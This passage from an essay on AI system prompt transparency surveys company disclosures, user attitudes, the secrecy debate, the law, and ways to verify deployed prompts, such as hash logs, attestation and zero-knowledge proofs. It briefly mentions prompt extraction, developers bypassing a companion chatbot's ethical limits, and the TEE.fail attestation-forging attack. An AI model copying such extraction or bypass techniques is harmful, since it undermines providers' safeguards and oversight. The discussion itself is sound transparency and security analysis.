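Outsiders often use these tests to infer facts that companies already have. Some companies publish part of that information, which can save a lot of testing. For example, in the published prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model that a user who selected Claude Fable 5.2 may have reached Opus 5 instead, because safeguards redirect questions on some topics. A passage about the original Fable 5 adds that these safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests.

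### What companies disclosed by late 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) covers eight companies as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and xAI published their chatbots' prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud published none for their leading systems.

xAI's record has since gone stale. On GitHub, xAI last updated its prompt repository on November 18, 2025, though it updated other repositories in September 2026. Lin and colleagues audited a prompt for a later model, Grok 4.2, so the public files are probably out of date. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

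| Company | What it publishes | What is missing | Latest record or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Core prompts for the Claude apps, with older versions | Versions used with web search, tool descriptions, the wording of reminders, prompts for Claude Code and Cowork | November 9, 2026 |
| xAI | Prompts for Grok's apps, its X bot and its API | Probably any changes since the last update | November 18, 2025 |
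| OpenAI | Codex instructions and the Model Spec | ChatGPT's prompt and the message added to API requests | 2026 for Codex, April 2026 for ChatGPT |
| Google | No prompt for the Gemini chatbot | The whole prompt | April 2026 |
| Meta | No prompt for its chatbots | The whole prompt | April 2026 |

xAI went further than the others in one respect. Its repository includes the text it places before developers' API requests, which is the kind of message that developers had to extract from GPT-5.

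Anthropic's record is the most current, but it has large gaps. The Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders that Anthropic can send during a conversation, including "cyber_warning" and "ip_reminder", but omits their wording. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noted in September that the published prompt for Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, yet the model could describe detailed rules for using it. The model's output attributed these rules to separate blocks of text that software adds depending on the features in use. That explanation comes from the model itself, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version of the core prompt.

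Even an incomplete archive lets outsiders see when a policy changes. Willison found a long new section in the Fable 5.1 prompt that forbids reproducing song lyrics. The section appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The archive can't show why Anthropic added it, but a user whose request for lyrics suddenly fails can find the rule responsible.

Operators can also benefit from published prompts. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. It largely dealt with this by updating the prompt for claude.ai, its chat website. Anthropic doesn't apply that prompt to the API, so Tallybook would get the model without the fix, but it could copy the relevant passages from the published prompt.

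In its Model Spec, OpenAI calls the document its main form of transparency and promises more disclosure when it significantly changes a model's behavior, for instance through system messages. But a developer can't learn from the Model Spec's general rules that a hidden message contains today's date or a length setting of 3. Willison (2025) observed that OpenAI mostly didn't seem to stop people from extracting its prompts, but an extracted copy may be incomplete.

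### What users want to know

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation*, surveyed 109 people about system prompts. The participants first read real examples from Anthropic and xAI, and weighed the benefits and risks. They then answered questions about disclosure and control:

| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Definitely want some transparency | 67.9% |
| Want it in certain situations | 21.1% |
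| Want none | 11.0% |
| Accept security risk as a valid argument against disclosure | 72.5% |
| Want some influence over the prompt | 78.9% |
| Want to edit it without restrictions | 8.3% |

The most common reason for wanting transparency was trust, which 74% selected. Many also wanted to know what the chatbot could do and wasn't allowed to do. More than half wanted information at first use, after updates, and in the settings.

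Participants differed in how much of the prompt they wanted to see. Across the different moments for showing it, the complete prompt was the most popular choice at 27%, followed by a summary at 23%. The complete prompt received 47% of choices in the settings, while summaries led at the start of a new chat with 39%. A short notice that links to the full text would therefore suit many of these users better than a page of several thousand words.

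The participants probably knew more about AI than most users. About 88% already knew or suspected that system prompts existed, and 44% used AI at least daily. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six points for the combined 89% who wanted some transparency. The survey also measured only what people said they wanted, and some might never open a prompt if a company provided it.

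### The case for secrecy

The main argument against publishing a prompt is that people could misuse it, by looking for gaps in the chatbot's safety rules or writing messages that imitate official instructions. Neumann and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason for confidentiality, along with protecting proprietary methods.

Security specialists generally reply that a prompt should never contain a real secret. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Cryptographers similarly hold that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

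Suppose Tallybook's prompt contains a database password and the instruction "Never refund more than €50". Anyone who extracts the prompt gets the password, and someone who has never seen the prompt might still get the model to issue a €500 refund. Keeping the prompt secret is poor protection in both cases. Tallybook should store the password where the model can't read it and have its payment software reject refunds above €50.

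This reply is weaker for safety instructions that software can't enforce. A list of the warning signs a model uses to recognize a dangerous request could help someone avoid them. That is a reason to withhold those lines and mark the gap, but the rest of the prompt could still be public. Secrecy is also least effective against the people it is meant to stop, because they are more likely than ordinary users to know how to extract a prompt.

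Companies also worry that competitors will copy their prompts. Some coding assistants' prompts do have long passages in common, as the comparison of leaked prompts showed, but competitors can already read each other's prompts through leaks. xAI's license lets others reuse its prompts but requires them to share modified versions on the same terms.

There is little public evidence for another concern, that publication could make companies slower to fix problems, especially if every edit attracts criticism. xAI edited the published prompt for its X bot several times during one week in July 2025, and Anthropic published two versions of the Opus 5 prompt ten days apart. A company could also make an urgent edit first and publish it an hour later.

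### Confidential review by outside auditors

Lin and colleagues propose confidential audits before a product launches. Independent auditors would check the prompt for manipulation, conflicts of interest, missing safeguards and unfairness. A prompt that met the standard could earn a public certificate. If it failed, the company would get a detailed report on what to fix.

This would address the worry about copying, and it could catch an instruction like WhatsApp's note about regulators before it affected customers. It would work less well for prompts that change every few days. A certificate from October 1 would mean little by October 15 unless auditors reviewed each edit or the certificate named the exact version it covered.

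The auditors would also need freedom to report bad results. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they worried about trade secrets. If a company could block an auditor's report, a missing certificate might be the only sign of a problem, and the public couldn't tell whether the company had failed the audit or never requested one.

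### What the law requires

None of the main AI rules of the European Union, the US government, California or New York gives users a general right to read a chatbot's system prompt.

| Rule | Does it reach system prompts? | Who would see them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not by name | Regulators, if they request them |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office |
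| US federal purchasing memo | Only if an agency asks | That agency |
| California's SB 53 | No | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody |

The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but not what instructions the AI has received. It also requires all providers of general-purpose models to document matters such as training, architecture and acceptable use, but the list of required items does not include the system prompt.

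The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which accompanies the Act, is more specific. Under Measure 7.1, signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each covered model, including "the system prompt". The chapter containing this measure applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Tallybook would not have to submit anything just because it builds on such a model.

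The EU code refers to a "prompt" in the singular, which leaves it unclear what a company has to submit, since the same model may have different instructions on a website, in a phone app and in an API. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the code covers all these versions. Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a nonpartisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but its API prompt did not. A regulator with only the chat version might think this instruction applied everywhere. Chan's reading is persuasive but isn't an official interpretation.

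The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. Since then, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models. Chan expects the code to serve as a benchmark even for companies that haven't signed it, because they have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law.

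The US rule concerns only what the federal government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 11, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, directs agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that decides it needs to know more may request other information, including system prompts and any prompts added by a reseller.

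The neutrality rule allows partisan judgments that the user prompted or that are "readily accessible to the end user". This might give vendors a reason to publish an opinionated prompt, but they could also comply by leaving the opinion out. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office extends it. Lawfare criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for being too lenient on existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable.

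The two state laws deal with catastrophic risks. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing such risks and a report on each new frontier model. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Neither law lists system prompts among the required disclosures. A developer that relied on a prompt to prevent a catastrophe might have to describe that safeguard, but it wouldn't have to provide the text. An edit like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa would not normally count as a reportable incident under either law.

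A company can still be liable for what its chatbot does. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for writing prompts to bypass an AI companion's ethical limits and produce prohibited content for profit. Investigators in such a case can obtain the prompt as evidence, but a user who suspects a problem has no comparable power.

### Why a published prompt is not proof

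A company can publish one prompt and use another, whether deliberately or by mistake. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed an instruction about not being afraid to offend people. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts and couldn't find that line. He recommended that xAI update its public repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. This would prevent forgotten updates but could still miss text that other software adds to the prompt later.

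Sometimes a model's behavior confirms part of a published prompt. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample reply to a parent who wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In it, the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison sent the parent's request, the model gave almost the same answer, including the axolotl. Such an odd match is strong evidence that the model had received this passage, but it doesn't show whether the model also received other instructions.

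Codex is easier to check because its software runs on the developer's computer and sends the instructions from there. The developer can inspect the outgoing request but cannot see anything OpenAI's servers add after it arrives.

Regulators have the same difficulty. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts companies submit with those outsiders have extracted. This could expose a large discrepancy, but the regulator would depend on leaks whose authenticity is often uncertain.

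### Signed logs

The easiest way to get stronger evidence than a company's word is to have the company sign a record of each input. The record can replace the text with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from it. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible.

The provider could hash each part of the input separately and then combine the results:

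receipt = H(H(system message), H(developer message), H(injected context), H(conversation))

H is the hash function. The provider signs the receipt, along with the time and the model's name, and sends it to the user with the reply. An auditor who has the published system message can hash it, combine it with the other three hashes, and check whether the receipt matches, without seeing the customer's conversation. The provider needs to mix a random number into short facts before hashing them. Otherwise, someone could find a user's location by hashing the name of every town in Ireland and looking for a match.

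To prevent itself from rewriting the record later, the provider could also add its receipts to a public log that allows additions but no deletions, as web browsers already require for website security certificates. The log would need little storage, because the provider could combine hashes in pairs until only one remained, then publish that single 32-byte hash for a billion replies. Showing that one receipt belongs to the batch would take about 30 more hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

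A signature proves what the provider claimed and when, but not that the claim was true. A dishonest provider could sign the hash of its public prompt and give the model a different prompt. A whistleblower or a court could later expose the signed statement as false.

Logs are more effective against mistakes, provided the software calculates the hash at the right point. In July 2025, a hash of the file on GitHub would have looked normal because the retired instructions came from other code. A hash of the final text, taken just before it reached Grok, would not have matched the hash of the published version.

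### Secure hardware

Some processors can report which software they are running, through a process called *remote attestation*. When a server starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one before it sends a message. Apple uses remote attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices, and publishes the software images for researchers to inspect.

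The hash could prove which prompt a chatbot used only if it covered the prompt, the model's weights, and the program that assembles the input. The program has to be included because a server could load the published prompt and then append a note from a help page. Someone also has to inspect the program, since a matching hash identifies it but does not show what it does.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark study, found that the protected mode slowed most typical language model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. The engineering work is probably a bigger burden than the slowdown, because the provider must publish and support a new hash for every update.

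Attestation is vulnerable because the provider usually controls the building where the machines run. In 2025, security researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations. Because the attack requires physical access, it is of little use to a distant hacker, but a provider could use it to deceive its own customers. Attestation therefore protects well against mistakes and against rogue employees without access to the machines, but less reliably against the company itself.

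### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would not require trust in the hardware. The provider publishes a hash-like commitment that ties it to its model's weights without revealing them. For each reply, it proves mathematically that those weights produced the reply from a particular input. The proof can keep both the weights and the system prompt secret.

Roughly, the provider turns the model's calculations into a huge set of equations and proves that its numbers satisfy them all. The user's software checks random combinations of the equations, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail. It can do this without repeating the calculation or learning the secret numbers.

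These proofs take much more computation than the other methods. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters, though the finished proof was under 200 kilobytes. Later systems may be faster, but leading chatbots use much larger models and write long replies. A provider could reduce the computation by proving only a random sample of replies, as long as it committed to every input and output before learning which ones an auditor would choose.

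The proof would show that the committed model produced the reply from the full input, including any hidden text, but not that the committed model is the one the company advertised. To check that, an evaluator would have to test the model and confirm that its weights match the commitment.

Attestation or a cryptographic proof could also make confidential review more useful. Auditors would approve the secret prompt used by Northlight, Tallybook's imaginary provider, and publish the prompt's hash. Each reply would then come with evidence that the model had received a prompt with that hash, so users could confirm that the approved prompt was in use without seeing it. Changing even one word would change the hash, so Northlight would need a fast way to get urgent fixes approved.
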